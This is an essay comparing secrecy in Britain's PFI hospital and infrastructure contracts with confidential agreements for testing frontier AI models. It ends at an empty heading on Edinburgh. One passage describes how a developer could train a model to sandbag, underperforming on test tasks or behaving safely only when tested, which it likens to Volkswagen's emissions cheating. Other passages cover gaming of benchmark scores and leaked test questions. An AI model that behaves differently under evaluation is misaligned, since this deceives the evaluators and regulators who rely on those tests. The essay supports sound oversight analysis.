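# Confidential contracts with private evaluators of frontier AI models, compared with PFI and other public-private partnerships

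## How PFI contracts and AI evaluation agreements work

The Private Finance Initiative (PFI), which began in 1992 and closed to new deals in 2018, was the British government's main scheme for public-private partnerships (PPPs). In a PPP, a private company finances, builds and usually runs a public asset, such as a school, hospital or road, under a long contract in return for payments from government or users. Public bodies and companies cited commercial confidentiality to withhold many of the contract terms, on the grounds that disclosure could harm a firm's business or the government's bargaining position. A quarter of a century after the first deals, the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, reported in *PFI and PF2* (2018) that it could identify no robust evaluation of how privately financed projects had performed.

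Governments have since begun to sign a different kind of closed agreement, which covers the testing of frontier AI models. These are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and governments want to know whether they could help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a computer network. The developers control the models, so governments have to agree on access with them, and some governments also bring in private firms to design or run the tests. Such a test is called an evaluation, and it is a structured check of what a model can do, how it tends to behave or how well its safeguards hold. The terms of these agreements, and many of the results, are largely confidential.

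Readers alarmed by the record of secret PFI terms might want governments to publish confidential AI evaluation agreements, or to leave them closed and have independent auditors examine them. Others might keep the terms confidential and doubt that PFI hospital contracts offer many lessons for AI evaluation. Which view is right depends partly on how similar the two kinds of agreement are, so this section explains how each works.

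### A PFI deal from signing to handback

Suppose a health trust wants a £100 million hospital. Under conventional procurement, the Treasury raises the money through taxes and borrowing, and the public sector pays a contractor to build it. Under PFI, a group of investors sets up a project company whose only business is this contract, and the company raises the money. About 90% (£90 million) is debt from banks or bondholders, and about 10% (£10 million) is equity, the money shareholders put in themselves. The shareholders probably include the construction firm.

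If the project goes badly, shareholders bear the losses before lenders do, and they expect a higher return for taking that risk. Lenders have run little risk once the building is finished, and the NAO knew of no operating PFI deal in which they had lost money. Shareholders have sometimes earned high returns. Those in the contract for the M25, London's orbital motorway, made about 31% a year over eight years, helped by a sale of their stake. Their return was probably high because the buyer accepted a lower one once the risky construction phase was over, though the project may also have been more profitable than its backers first forecast.

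The project company hires a builder and firms to maintain and service the building. It bears the risk of construction overruns, and the trust pays nothing until the hospital is ready for use. From then on the trust pays a regular unitary charge, usually for 25 to 30 years. The charge covers loan repayments, interest, dividends and maintenance, and in some deals services such as cleaning. The parties agree the payments at the start and link some or all of them to inflation. Across the programme, about half of the annual charges went on debt and financing costs, and the rest on operating and maintaining the assets.

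The charge is also the trust's main way of controlling quality. When an operating theatre is out of use, or cleaning falls below the agreed standard, the trust can reduce its payment. The project company generally passes the loss on to the subcontractor that caused the problem.

Once it has signed the contract, the trust cannot easily change what it has agreed to pay for. A local authority wanted about £60,000 of extra building work in a PFI school, but fees took the bill above £100,000. The authority challenged the fees and won a partial reduction. Liverpool City Council was paying around £4 million a year for Parklands High School, which stood empty. The school had cost an estimated £24 million to build, and the council still expected to pay £47 million for it between 2017-18 and 2027-28.

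Ending a contract early is also expensive. Under the standard terms in use since 2004, a public body that chooses to end a contract must repay the outstanding debt and, in most cases, compensate the shareholders. If banks provided the debt, the public body must also pay to cancel the interest rate swaps, which fix the interest rate for the life of the deal. Cancelling these swaps became costly because interest rates fell steeply after most of the contracts began. Among the 75 largest deals, the NAO found 33 project companies that disclosed swaps. They owed £10.0 billion in debt, and breaking the swaps would have cost another £2.3 billion.

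When the contract expires, the payments stop and the public body usually takes over the asset, which should be in the condition the contract specified decades earlier. This stage is called handback. Contracts from the 2000s are now reaching it, and law firms such as Anthony Collins regularly write about it, as in *PFI Fridays #7* (2025).

Why would a government finance a hospital this way when it can borrow more cheaply itself? The Treasury's answer was that a private company carrying the risks would build and run the asset more efficiently, or produce a better one, and that the gain could outweigh the dearer finance. The gain had to be large. A government estimate of 2010 put the cost of PFI capital at 2 to 3.75 percentage points above the interest on government bonds, and over 30 years a gap of that size compounds. For a loan of size P at annual interest rate r, repaid in n equal yearly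 instalments, each instalment is

P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n).

Total interest on £100 million borrowed over 30 years is £34 million at a rate of 2% and £73 million at 4%. Savings elsewhere in the project have to cover the difference.

A contract is value for money if it gives the public more benefit for its cost than the best alternative would have. Officials tried to assess this before signing by comparing each deal with a public sector comparator, an estimate of what the same project would cost under public finance.

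Efficiency aside, PFI was attractive because most of the debt stayed out of the headline measure of government debt, and construction costs did not count up front against a department's budget. Five of the six departments that could answer the question told the NAO that their capital budgets would not have covered the new investment without PFI. A department in that position has a reason to sign whether or not the deal is good value, which is part of why outsiders wanted to see the terms.

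### The programme's size, and PPP policy in 2026

The NAO counted 716 projects under construction or in operation, with a combined capital value of £59.4 billion. The count includes a few deals under PF2, a revised version launched in 2012 with the same basic structure. Public bodies paid £10.3 billion in unitary charges in 2016-17, close to 3% of departments' cash budgets, and future charges running into the 2040s came to another £199 billion. These charges cover decades of maintenance and services as well as construction, and they rise with inflation, so their ratio to the capital value, more than three to one, is a poor measure of value.

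PFI was never the government's normal way to build. More than 90% of its capital investment is publicly financed. New PFI deals fell from an average of 55 a year in the five years to 2007-08 to one in 2016-17. The CBI's *The story so far* dates the government's halt on new PFI and PF2 agreements to October 2018, though existing contracts continued.

Private finance is returning to the health service in England, although ministers reject the PFI label. NHS England's *Neighbourhood health centre guidance for regions and integrated care boards* describes a plan for 250 local health centres by 2035, 120 of them by 2030. Public capital should pay for about 20% of the new buildings, and PPPs for the rest. *Four in five new neighbourhood health centres to be built* (Tanner, 2026) reports that 56 of the first 70 new buildings will rely on private finance. The health minister Karin Smyth (2025) had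 said in *NHS*, a written answer to Parliament, that the government would explore PPPs for taxpayer-funded projects "in very limited circumstances". That limit evidently applies to the kinds of project that can use PPPs, since private finance will pay for most of the new buildings in this one.

The contract was still being developed in March 2026. In a 2025 notice to potential bidders, the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) gave an indicative capital cost of £1 billion and an estimated tender date of June 2026, and warned that the programme might change significantly. Smyth (2026), in *Neighbourhood Health Centres*, told Parliament that the department would budget for the projects as if they were on the government's balance sheet, so that it could manage them transparently and keep them affordable. Smyth ended by saying, in effect, that the government was not bringing back PFI. If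 the Treasury keeps to that budgeting rule, much of the old accounting appeal of private finance disappears.

In an earlier answer on *Neighbourhood Health Centres*, Smyth (2025) said the department had no plans to publish the business case for the new model, because business cases outside the government's portfolio of major projects are not normally published. So the argument over confidential PPP documents in Britain concerns current practice as well as what officials did in the 1990s.

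### Four kinds of AI evaluation agreement

PFI had a standard contract, which the Treasury revised several times. AI evaluation has no equivalent, and phrases like "testing agreement" cover arrangements that differ in almost all the ways relevant here. The table sorts these arrangements by who pays, who gets access to the model and who sees the results.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who gets access | Who sees the results |
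|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with government | Typically each side covers its own costs | Government testers | Officials and the developer; the public sees what they release |
| Government with a private evaluator | The government under an ordinary contract; under a research agreement, each side contributes resources | The evaluator, and sometimes officials | The evaluator and officials; the public sees what they release |
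| Developer with a private evaluator | The developer, or the evaluator's own funders | The evaluator | The developer, and others as far as the agreement allows |
| Audit required by law | Usually the developer | The auditor | Whoever the statute names, such as a regulator |

The most prominent agreements are between developers and governments. The US government's tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It started as the US AI Safety Institute and was called CAISI from June 2025 until 2026. Britain's tester is the AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

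NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement covering Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, gives the clearest account of how such an agreement works in practice. The developers let government staff evaluate models before and after release. They frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do when it doesn't refuse. Evaluators from across government may take part, and some of the testing can happen in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not mention either side paying the other a fee.

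In a PFI deal, such as one for a hospital, the private party supplies an asset and the public pays for it over decades. When officials test an AI model, the private party is the firm that developed it, and it supplies access to the model. The public pays mainly for the testers' time and equipment. Since there may be no price to hide, confidentiality chiefly covers the officials' findings and the conditions of their access.

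Most of the known government agreements are of this sort, giving officials access. Fewer involve a private evaluator, meaning a company or non-profit that designs or runs evaluations and is neither the developer nor a government body. Secret outsourcing contracts, for which PFI seems the obvious precedent, are therefore the less common case in AI testing.

A private evaluator can also work for the developer. The agreement is then between two private parties, so the PFI question of whether taxpayers overpaid does not arise unless public money is involved in some other way. The concern is instead about conflicts of interest, which Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, count among the main problems when AI companies assess their own models. Hiring an outsider reduces that problem, but the developer still chooses the evaluator and may be paying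 it. An audit required by law removes some of the developer's discretion, because the developer cannot refuse it and the law can specify who reads the report.

Thurnherr and colleagues instead classify evaluations by who develops them. They distinguish evaluations developed by government, by government and a contractor together, by third parties with grants, and by the AI companies themselves. They add that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting one can be unclear. It is unclear in the most clear-cut American case of a government working with a private evaluator.

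### The Scale AI agreement and DualChem

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that builds testing and evaluation systems for public and private customers. In February 2025 it signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside party do research together.

When it announced the agreement, Scale AI said that its research arm and the American institute would develop test methods jointly. Developers of any size could then volunteer to have Scale test their models, and could choose whether to share the results with the institute or its counterparts abroad. Governments would not have to pay for building all the testing capacity themselves. Scale would therefore both help write the tests and run them. Developers could withhold results they disliked from the government, which is very different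 from PFI, where the public body is the customer and has at least a contractual claim to the service it pays for.

The first published product, DualChem, came some twenty months later, in October 2026. It is a chemistry benchmark (a standardised test for AI models). The original announcement had listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), Scale's own account, says that CAISSI and other government experts informed the benchmark's scope and the classification of its questions, while Scale provided the evaluation expertise.

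DualChem has 600 questions on topics such as molecular design, synthesis and purification, written by chemistry experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, whereas earlier safety benchmarks often consist of openly harmful requests. A graduate student running an experiment might need the answers, but so might someone trying to make a dangerous substance. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which averaged around 50% accuracy, and the best reached about 67%.

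Two further results would matter to a government that relied on refusals as its main safeguard. Models often recognised that a question had possible harmful uses but answered it anyway, so recognising the risk was only weakly connected with refusing. When Scale asked models to rate how serious the potential misuse was, their ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

Scale also measured uplift, which is how much a model helps a person beyond what they already know. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on the tasks unaided and about 48% with a model's help. FedScoop quoted Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, as wanting to learn how much a novice could gain, but people with chemistry degrees are hardly novices. The assisted score is also close to what the average model scored alone, so the participants may have mostly passed on the model's answers.

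So outsiders can read the main findings of this work and learn which side chose the subject, but Scale withholds the test data. DualChem is a held-out test, which means the testers keep its questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. Fenkell's reason was that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they do well on familiar questions without having the ability that the questions should measure. PFI had no real equivalent, since publishing a hospital's contract does not make the hospital work any worse. Overfitting is a reason to withhold the questions, but not the terms of the agreement or information about other work under way, on which Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could not share details.

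The federal statute on CRADAs, part of the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act, allows a laboratory to contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to the joint work. The laboratory may not give funds to a non-federal partner, although the partner may give funds to the laboratory. CAISI therefore could not pay Scale for DualChem under this agreement, so there is no contract price to which the central PFI question, whether the public paid a private company too much, could apply. An auditor could still ask how many hours government chemists spent on the question taxonomy and whether they might have used that time better.

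Scale still gains experience and an association with a government tester, both of which it can use to sell evaluations to developers or other agencies. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in any domain the government cared about. If an agency accepts that offer through an ordinary procurement contract, the work will then have a price, which the agency can compare with a rival bid or the cost of an in-house team.

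## The case for keeping the terms confidential

Firms that bid for evaluation contracts will probably ask the agency to keep their figures from rivals, as PFI bidders did. They can give better reasons than a wish to hide large profits, arguing that confidentiality encourages bidders to share good ideas and keeps prices down, and that an auditor who can see everything protects the public.

### What bidders and ministers said about PFI

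A firm with a good idea for designing or running a public building would not want the client to pass it to a competitor. Copyright protects an architect's drawings, but not an idea such as a ward layout that needs fewer night staff. Beckitt (1999) argued in *The requirement for commercial confidentiality in the light of legal duties* that a public body could guarantee protection for such ideas "only by enforcement of strict confidentiality".

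Costs and margins raise a similar problem. Suppose the winner of a hospital contract expects a 14% return, and the trust publishes its financial model, the spreadsheet that sets out its costs, borrowing and profit. A rival that would have accepted 12% on the next hospital can now ask for 13.5% and still expect to undercut the winner. The government then pays more because it published the figures. (If the rival had planned to ask for 16%, publication might bring the price down instead.)

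Confidentiality also protects the government's bargaining position, since a contractor who can read the last deal knows which concessions the government made. Wilson, acting manager of the New Zealand Treasury's National Infrastructure Unit, cited this reason when answering an information request, saying that the Crown needs "to negotiate without disadvantage or prejudice". Firms can also argue that they relied on a promise of confidentiality. Before Britain had a Freedom of Information Act, many public bodies signed contracts on the understanding that most commercial information would stay confidential, according to *Freedom of Information Act Awareness Guidance No. 5*. A firm that priced a 30-year deal on that basis could fairly object to a later change in the rules.

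The argument that an auditor's access makes publication unnecessary is clearest in a parliamentary answer of July 2002. Hansard, Parliament's official record, records that the MP Martin Caton asked the health department to release withheld details of NHS PFI contracts after three years, so that people could assess their value for money, and to give the information to genuine research bodies. These were modest requests, since three-year-old figures are less useful to a rival and researchers could have signed confidentiality agreements. The minister, John Hutton, agreed to neither. He replied that the National Audit Office had "indefinite access to all information in the business cases" and contracts, which allowed independent assessments of value for money. He relied entirely on the auditor's role and did not claim that release would harm anyone.

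Official policy at the time was more open than this suggests. That February, the Treasury minister Andrew Smith had told MPs that departments decided what to publish (Hansard, 2002). Guidance from 1998 encouraged them to assume they would release information unless doing so was against the public interest or would breach privacy or a confidence. According to Beckitt, the guidance also warned public bodies not to use "commercial confidentiality" as an excuse, and recommended disclosing what they were buying and on what general terms.

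The access Hutton described was substantial, at least on paper. Under the Treasury's standard contract, *Standardisation of PFI Contracts* (2007), the project company had to keep full records of its costs, including finance and payments to subcontractors. It also had to give the public body the lenders' financial model, and a new copy within 30 days of any change. The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, could examine and copy the cost records. An auditor can learn far more from those papers than the public can from a redacted contract.

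The NAO itself has argued that confidentiality helps it learn more. In January 2024, someone asked for the data and assumptions its 2018 report had used to compare the cost of a PF2 project with the public sector comparator. The NAO (2024) released the data but withheld the assumptions, which a department had provided in confidence. It said auditors need a "safe space" because officials who expect publication will volunteer less. It could still use its legal right to demand documents, but expected that to be slower and more expensive than asking.

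That is a good reason to let auditors keep some information confidential. But the requester wanted the assumptions to check that the NAO had compared like with like, and six years after publication no outsider could do so.

### What AI developers and evaluators hide from each other

A health trust might hide the most it was willing to pay, but it had to tell the project company how it would judge the building. An AI evaluator has reason to hide how it will judge the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call the resulting conflict the mutual privacy problem. Let P_M be the information that the model's developer wants to keep from the evaluator, and R_E the information that the evaluator needs from the developer. They have a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

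P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅.

The problem is mutual if the evaluator's secrets, P_E, also overlap with what the developer needs to know, R_M:

P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

The evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer would rather keep under its control. The developer also wants to know that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. It can check by watching the test, but then it sees the questions.

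Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are probably the developer's most valuable secret. Anyone with a copy can run the model and try to remove its safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case as an example of accidental exposure.

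Their report came out of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. With Google's support, it consulted 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluators and government. The report uses three levels of access:

- Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers.
- Grey-box: the evaluator also gets partial information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or can train it further on new data.
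- White-box: the evaluator can inspect everything, including weights, training data and internal safety findings.

Hurel and colleagues then rate different kinds of access against risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. They rate permission to read the model's internals as a high risk for theft and accidental exposure, and permission to change them as a high risk for tampering. They rate ordinary querying as only a medium risk for theft, but a high risk for finding ways around the safeguards. The ratings are expert judgements, which they call indicative.

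They conclude that outside access needs protection matched to the risk, "not a blanket restriction". They recommend controls such as expiring credentials, security screening of evaluators' staff and duties to destroy data afterwards. A developer could adopt all of these controls and still publish the agreement that imposes them.

An unreleased model's capabilities are also sensitive, because a rival that learns of them can change its own plans. The British government's AI Security Institute describes its precautions in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It divides its staff into groups with different access, shares information only with those who need it, and assigns one code name to each main AI company and another to each round of pre-release testing.

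Private evaluators accept similar restrictions. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. One excerpt treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and counts each version of a model separately. This restriction should end at release for the public version. But developers seldom release the version without safeguards, so results from it could stay confidential long after launch unless OpenAI agrees to publication. Those results are often the best evidence of what the model could do if misused.

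### Why a leaked test loses its worth

Scale keeps DualChem's questions secret to prevent overfitting, which would make the scores misleading. Questions can also leak into training data by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models, and research showing that leaks inflate scores more for larger models.

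A developer could also cheat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a developer training its model to underperform on particular test tasks, or to behave safely only on those tasks. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official test, and let the emission controls underperform at other times. Volkswagen probably could not have done this so precisely without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer might not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the model throughout.

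Evaluators have trouble keeping their questions secret because they usually run tests on the developer's computers. The developer can promise not to log the questions, but the evaluator may have no way to check. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, therefore test commercial models on a "semi-private" set and hold another set back entirely. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wants guarantees against logging, and says that companies need enough information to trust and act on its results "without revealing our full testing methodology". Yet Hurel and colleagues recommend, among other protections against model theft, that developers and evaluators log and review test sessions. A developer that does so could break the promise AISI wants. Trask and colleagues have piloted secure computing as a way to resolve this conflict.

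*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulated 13 benchmarks and found that private questions reduced the gaming of scores unevenly, and that gaming got worse on some benchmarks. Hidden methods can also make a test less thorough. After one early outside audit, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluator find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about the evaluator's approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more access and information, even if evaluators sometimes have to rediscover what the developer already knows. Their preference seems right for tests that a developer has an incentive to pass, though it makes the evaluator's access even more important.

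Findings can be dangerous to publish. A report that a model helps with making a chemical weapon might include the prompt that got past the safeguards, or a technical step that an attacker was missing. AISI was still working out how to share findings that touched on national security, even with the developer. The danger is a strong reason to withhold the prompt and the technical step, but a weaker reason to withhold the conclusion that the safeguards failed.

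### Sorting the terms item by item

The AI secrets are real, and some have no equivalent in PFI, but a single clause can cover all of them and much else. In OpenAI's contract excerpts, the definition of confidential information includes facts about its technology, the evaluator's own work product and "the terms and conditions of this Agreement". A good reason for protecting the technology doesn't automatically justify keeping the terms confidential.

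British information law already treats information given in confidence separately from commercial interests. The Freedom of Information Act protects information that someone provided in confidence if they could sue for breach of confidence over its release, according to Ministry of Defence guidance (2008). The Act also protects commercial interests, but officials must weigh the public interest before withholding information on that ground. They must also show that release would harm those interests or be likely to, according to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

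Hasan's *The right response* describes how the ICO applied this in 2009 to an IT contract between the Department of Health and BT. The department argued that rivals would learn BT's negotiating positions, and that suppliers would gain an advantage over the department in other talks. The ICO rejected both claims. It thought the contract was too unusual to reveal much about other deals. The contract was also nearly 14 months old when the request came in, and the parties had since renegotiated parts of it.

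The requester had said he did not want the prices or detailed technical specifications, so the decision is better evidence against hiding legal terms than against hiding prices. The point about unusual contracts would also be weaker for PFI, where hospital deals were similar to one another, although the Treasury had already published much of the standard wording.

The same kind of sorting for AI evaluation might look like this:

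| Item | How long the reason for secrecy lasts | What the parties could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | While the model is valuable or dangerous | The level of access the evaluator had |
| Unreleased capabilities | Until release, for the released version | Test dates and main results, after release |
| Test questions | Until the evaluator retires the test | Subject, number of questions and overall scores |
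| Dangerous findings | While the details would help an attacker | The conclusion, without prompts or technical steps |
| Bid prices and margins | Mainly until the next similar tender | The total price |

*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for AI agents that operate computers through the screen, has a hidden part that is run only if the model's provider gives an adequate guarantee about data retention. The paper recommends recording the model's name and version, the date, the version of the test and the aggregate results, none of which reveals a question.

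A leaked price doesn't help a model pass a test, so a firm that wants to keep the price confidential has to rely on the old argument about rival bidders. That argument is stronger for cost breakdowns and margins than for the total price. A standard British government schedule, *Joint Schedule 4 (Commercially Sensitive Information)* (2020), limits protection to what is "genuinely commercially sensitive", with an end date where possible. Contracts can protect much more. In a deal with the operator of some of its facilities, Sheffield City Council (2025) listed all payment information and the financial models as commercially sensitive until a set date.

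When a developer pays the evaluator, the amount also matters for independence. OpenAI says that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This is reassuring about any single test, but an evaluator that gets half its income from one developer might still worry about losing the next contract. Outsiders can't judge that risk without some idea of the sums.

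Only the details of the work's scope are sensitive. An attacker could benefit from a list of the specific attack routes that worry a government, but the general subjects are already public. The AI Security Institute names chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour among its priorities.

Hiding the evaluator's name could improve security, because thieves who knew it could target the evaluator's staff for their passwords. But OpenAI has named several of its outside testers, including METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, so it evidently considers that risk manageable. If the name would reveal that a new model is coming, the parties can wait until the model's release to disclose it.

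Secrecy is hardest to defend for the terms on publication, because readers need them to interpret an evaluator's silence. An evaluator that has published nothing may have found nothing, or the developer may have refused permission. OpenAI reviews and approves publications, and says it does so to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. A narrower clause could let a developer remove listed secrets within a fixed time but not change the conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's access, notes or records could undermine its independence. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its clause, which shows that a developer can disclose such terms without revealing anything about its models.

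### An insider who can report

Confidentiality protects the public only if some insider has the data, the skill to interpret it and the freedom to report what they find. Hutton could point to the NAO, which had access to the contracts, employed people who could read a financial model and published its findings. Even so, the NAO could not establish whether PFI had been good value.

AI evaluators are in a weaker position on all three. Most get their data through voluntary agreements, and Bucknall and colleagues point out that a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can walk away. The AI Security Institute has one of the largest teams of safety testers in the world, but in its early account it judged the science too young for anyone to certify a model as safe. A skilled insider with full access might therefore still be unable to tell the public with confidence whether a model is safe.

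Freedom to report is the condition the parties could most easily meet, because they write the clause themselves. An evaluator working under OpenAI's published terms currently needs written approval before it can report a problem in an unreleased model, whereas the NAO can criticise a PFI hospital without a contractor's approval.

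## The case for publishing the contracts

When John Hutton refused to release NHS contract details in 2002, he assumed that secrecy did no harm as long as the National Audit Office could read the papers. PFI's critics thought secrecy did harm even if auditors could see the contracts, because it kept the terms from other public bodies negotiating similar deals.

### How secrecy could make a deal worse

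The critics' argument has four steps, though no critic sets it out in quite this way. A hospital trust that can't see other trusts' contracts can't tell whether its own terms are normal, so it bargains badly. The contract then leaves investors with gains that nobody on the public side expected. When someone later asks whether the deal was good, the officials who approved it control the evidence.

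The two sides had unequal information. The NAO noted in *Lessons from PFI and other projects* (2011) that local bodies negotiated and managed most PFI contracts separately, while investors built up portfolios. A fund with stakes in twenty hospitals knows the terms of twenty deals, but a trust building its only hospital may know just one. The NAO also found that public bodies generally had weaker commercial skills than the firms they faced and little data on what investors earned.

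Even with the papers, it was hard to tell what the public was paying investors for. The government justified the higher cost of PFI finance by the risks that investors took on. Pollock, Price and Player (2004), in *Public risk for private gain?*, pointed out that the project company passed most of those risks to its builder and service firms, which often owned shares in it. Such a firm could take its reward as profit on the building work or as dividends, and an outsider couldn't tell how much of either was payment for risk. They reviewed eight NAO studies and concluded that the government's claim about risk was "largely unevaluated" for central government projects. They wrote the paper for UNISON, a public service union that opposed PFI, but a committee of MPs had made a similar complaint in 2003.

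The main contract doesn't show the builder's margin, so publishing it alone wouldn't have solved this problem. The critics also need the subcontracts and the financial model, which firms have better reasons to protect.

A rail project in Canada illustrates the last step, control of the evidence. *Implications of Private-Public Partnerships on the Development of Urban Public Transit Infrastructure* (Siemiatycki, 2006) traces the planning of a line between Vancouver, its airport and the suburb of Richmond. The project's managers withheld the public sector comparator and the value-for-money report from the public, and some information from the regional politicians who had to approve the funding. Instead they released reports by consultants who were bound by confidentiality clauses. PricewaterhouseCoopers helped write the comparator and KPMG reviewed it, and both belonged to a national association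 for public-private partnerships. People repeatedly asked for the province's auditor general to review the process during planning, but were unsuccessful.

The regional transit board rejected the line twice and then approved it at C$1.56 billion. The lower of the two final bids was C$340 million higher. After design cuts and then some late additions, the final price was C$1.9 billion. One director said that even board members hadn't known how much of the line the builder would dig from the surface, closing the streets above, because the bidder's method was secret.

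Siemiatycki doesn't show that secrecy raised the price, and construction costs in Vancouver were rising anyway. The province had built two earlier lines conventionally, and they drew similar complaints about a lack of openness. But in this case elected politicians voted on a contract without information that its managers had.

The Institute for Government (2018), a British think tank, criticised the Treasury for deciding not to publish new official work on private finance as a single review. It also mentioned a rumour that ministers had suppressed an earlier review, from 2001-02.

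### The Norfolk and Norwich refinancing

The best-known unexpected gain came from a hospital in Norwich. In January 1998 the Norfolk and Norwich trust signed one of the first PFI hospital contracts with Octagon, a project company. The hospital opened in 2001, and in December 2003 Octagon replaced its bank loans with a larger bond. The NAO's *The Refinancing of the Norfolk and Norwich PFI Hospital* (2005) gives the figures, which came from Octagon's records.

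Lenders charge more and lend less before a hospital is built. By 2003 the hospital was running to plan, lenders had become comfortable with PFI, and general interest rates had fallen. Octagon could therefore increase its main debt from £200 million to £306 million and repay it over a longer period. It didn't need the extra money to run the hospital, so it paid its shareholders early. The total gain was £115.5 million, on a building with a capital value of £229 million.

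| | Present value of shareholders' expected returns | Internal rate of return |
|---|---|---|
| At signing, 1998 | £47.3 million | 18.9% |
| Just before the refinancing | £35.4 million | 15.9% |
| After the refinancing and the trust's share | £117.0 million | 60.4% |

The internal rate of return is the annual rate r at which an investor's payments in and out, C_t in each year t, balance once they are discounted:

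Σ C_t / (1 + r)^t = 0.

The rate of return is very sensitive to timing. An investor who doubles their money in two years earns 41% a year, while one who takes ten years earns about 7%. The 60.4% therefore doesn't mean that Octagon's shareholders would earn 60% every year until the contract ended, a reading the NAO warned against. The present values, which more than tripled, are a better guide.

The trust received £33.9 million, or 29% of the gain, although its original contract entitled it to nothing. A 2001 amendment promised it 10% of any gain on the borrowing for some extra building work. Most of the money came from a voluntary code that the Treasury negotiated with the industry in 2002, which gave public bodies 30% of refinancing gains on early deals. The code followed reports by the NAO and MPs that drew attention to such gains. Publicity about earlier deals was therefore probably worth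 around £30 million to this trust, though that publicity came from auditors and Parliament, not from published contracts.

The trust also agreed to extend the contract by five years, to 2037, and to accept that it could owe up to £257.3 million more than before if it ended the contract early. Its advisers assumed that early termination was unlikely and put the expected cost of this risk at between £3.7 million and £10.7 million, well below the trust's share of the gain. The annual payment fell by £3.6 million, and half of that reduction came from the extension.

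Edward Leigh chaired the Public Accounts Committee (PAC), the group of MPs that follows up the NAO's work. He called the deal "the unacceptable face of capitalism", according to The Independent's *Consortium condemned over £100m windfall profit from NHS*. Public Finance's *Norfolk trust defends refinancing deal* (2006) reported that the trust rejected the criticism of its own role.

Publication would probably not have protected the trust in 1998, because comparison helps only when somebody has already negotiated better terms. Octagon's lenders charged 1.35 percentage points above the benchmark rate during construction, and lenders to six other early PFI hospitals charged between 1.3 and 1.5. Other early contracts also lacked terms for sharing refinancing gains. If the trust had read them all, it would have concluded that its own terms were normal.

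Norwich was also an extreme case. Most early PFI contracts assumed that investors would earn 15% to 17%, according to the NAO's *Update on PFI debt refinancing and the PFI equity market* (2006). Among refinanced projects that gave figures to the NAO, returns ended up ranging from under 10% to over 70%. Returns had changed little in about half of these projects and were above 50% in four, a fifth of the total.

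Investors' returns are only part of what the public pays. In a Treasury model of a typical hospital, which the NAO reproduced, having the private sector carry the risks accounted for 17% of the contract's cost. If better information had cut that by a third, the public would have saved about 6% of the total. That saving is well worth having across a programme of this size, but it is too small to have made a bad hospital deal good.

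### What investors earned by selling their shares

Investors could also make money by selling their stake, as the M25's shareholders did, and the public side knew much less about those gains. Suppose shares in a newly opened hospital are expected to pay £1.5 million a year for 30 years. Investors who wanted a 15% annual return before construction would have valued those payments at about £9.8 million. Once the hospital is open, a pension fund willing to accept 8% would pay about £16.9 million for them. The sellers gain about £7 million, and the hospital trust pays the same charge as before.

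A gain like that doesn't prove that the public overpaid, since some of the early investors' other projects may have lost money. To judge whether 15% was too much, the Treasury would need to know the returns on both good and bad projects. But the NAO found little transparency in 2011 about the prices at which investors sold their shares.

In *Committee publishes report on Private finance initiative* (2011), the PAC suspected that the first investors were making excessive profits from share sales, but it lacked the information to know. It accused investors of hiding behind commercial confidentiality and wanted freedom of information law to cover private companies that provide public services. In a later report, the PAC put some investors' returns as high as 60%, according to Out-Law, a law firm's news service, though that figure doesn't show what returns were typical.

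The UK government replied to the 2011 report that October, accepting that more openness about gains, losses and share sales would help officials judge the price of new deals. This is close to the critics' argument about comparison. The government refused to seek a share of gains on existing contracts because investors might then doubt that Britain would honour its agreements. It also had no plans to extend the law to contractors, and said that anyone who thought officials had wrongly withheld information could complain to the Information Commissioner.

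### How the Edinburgh contract came out

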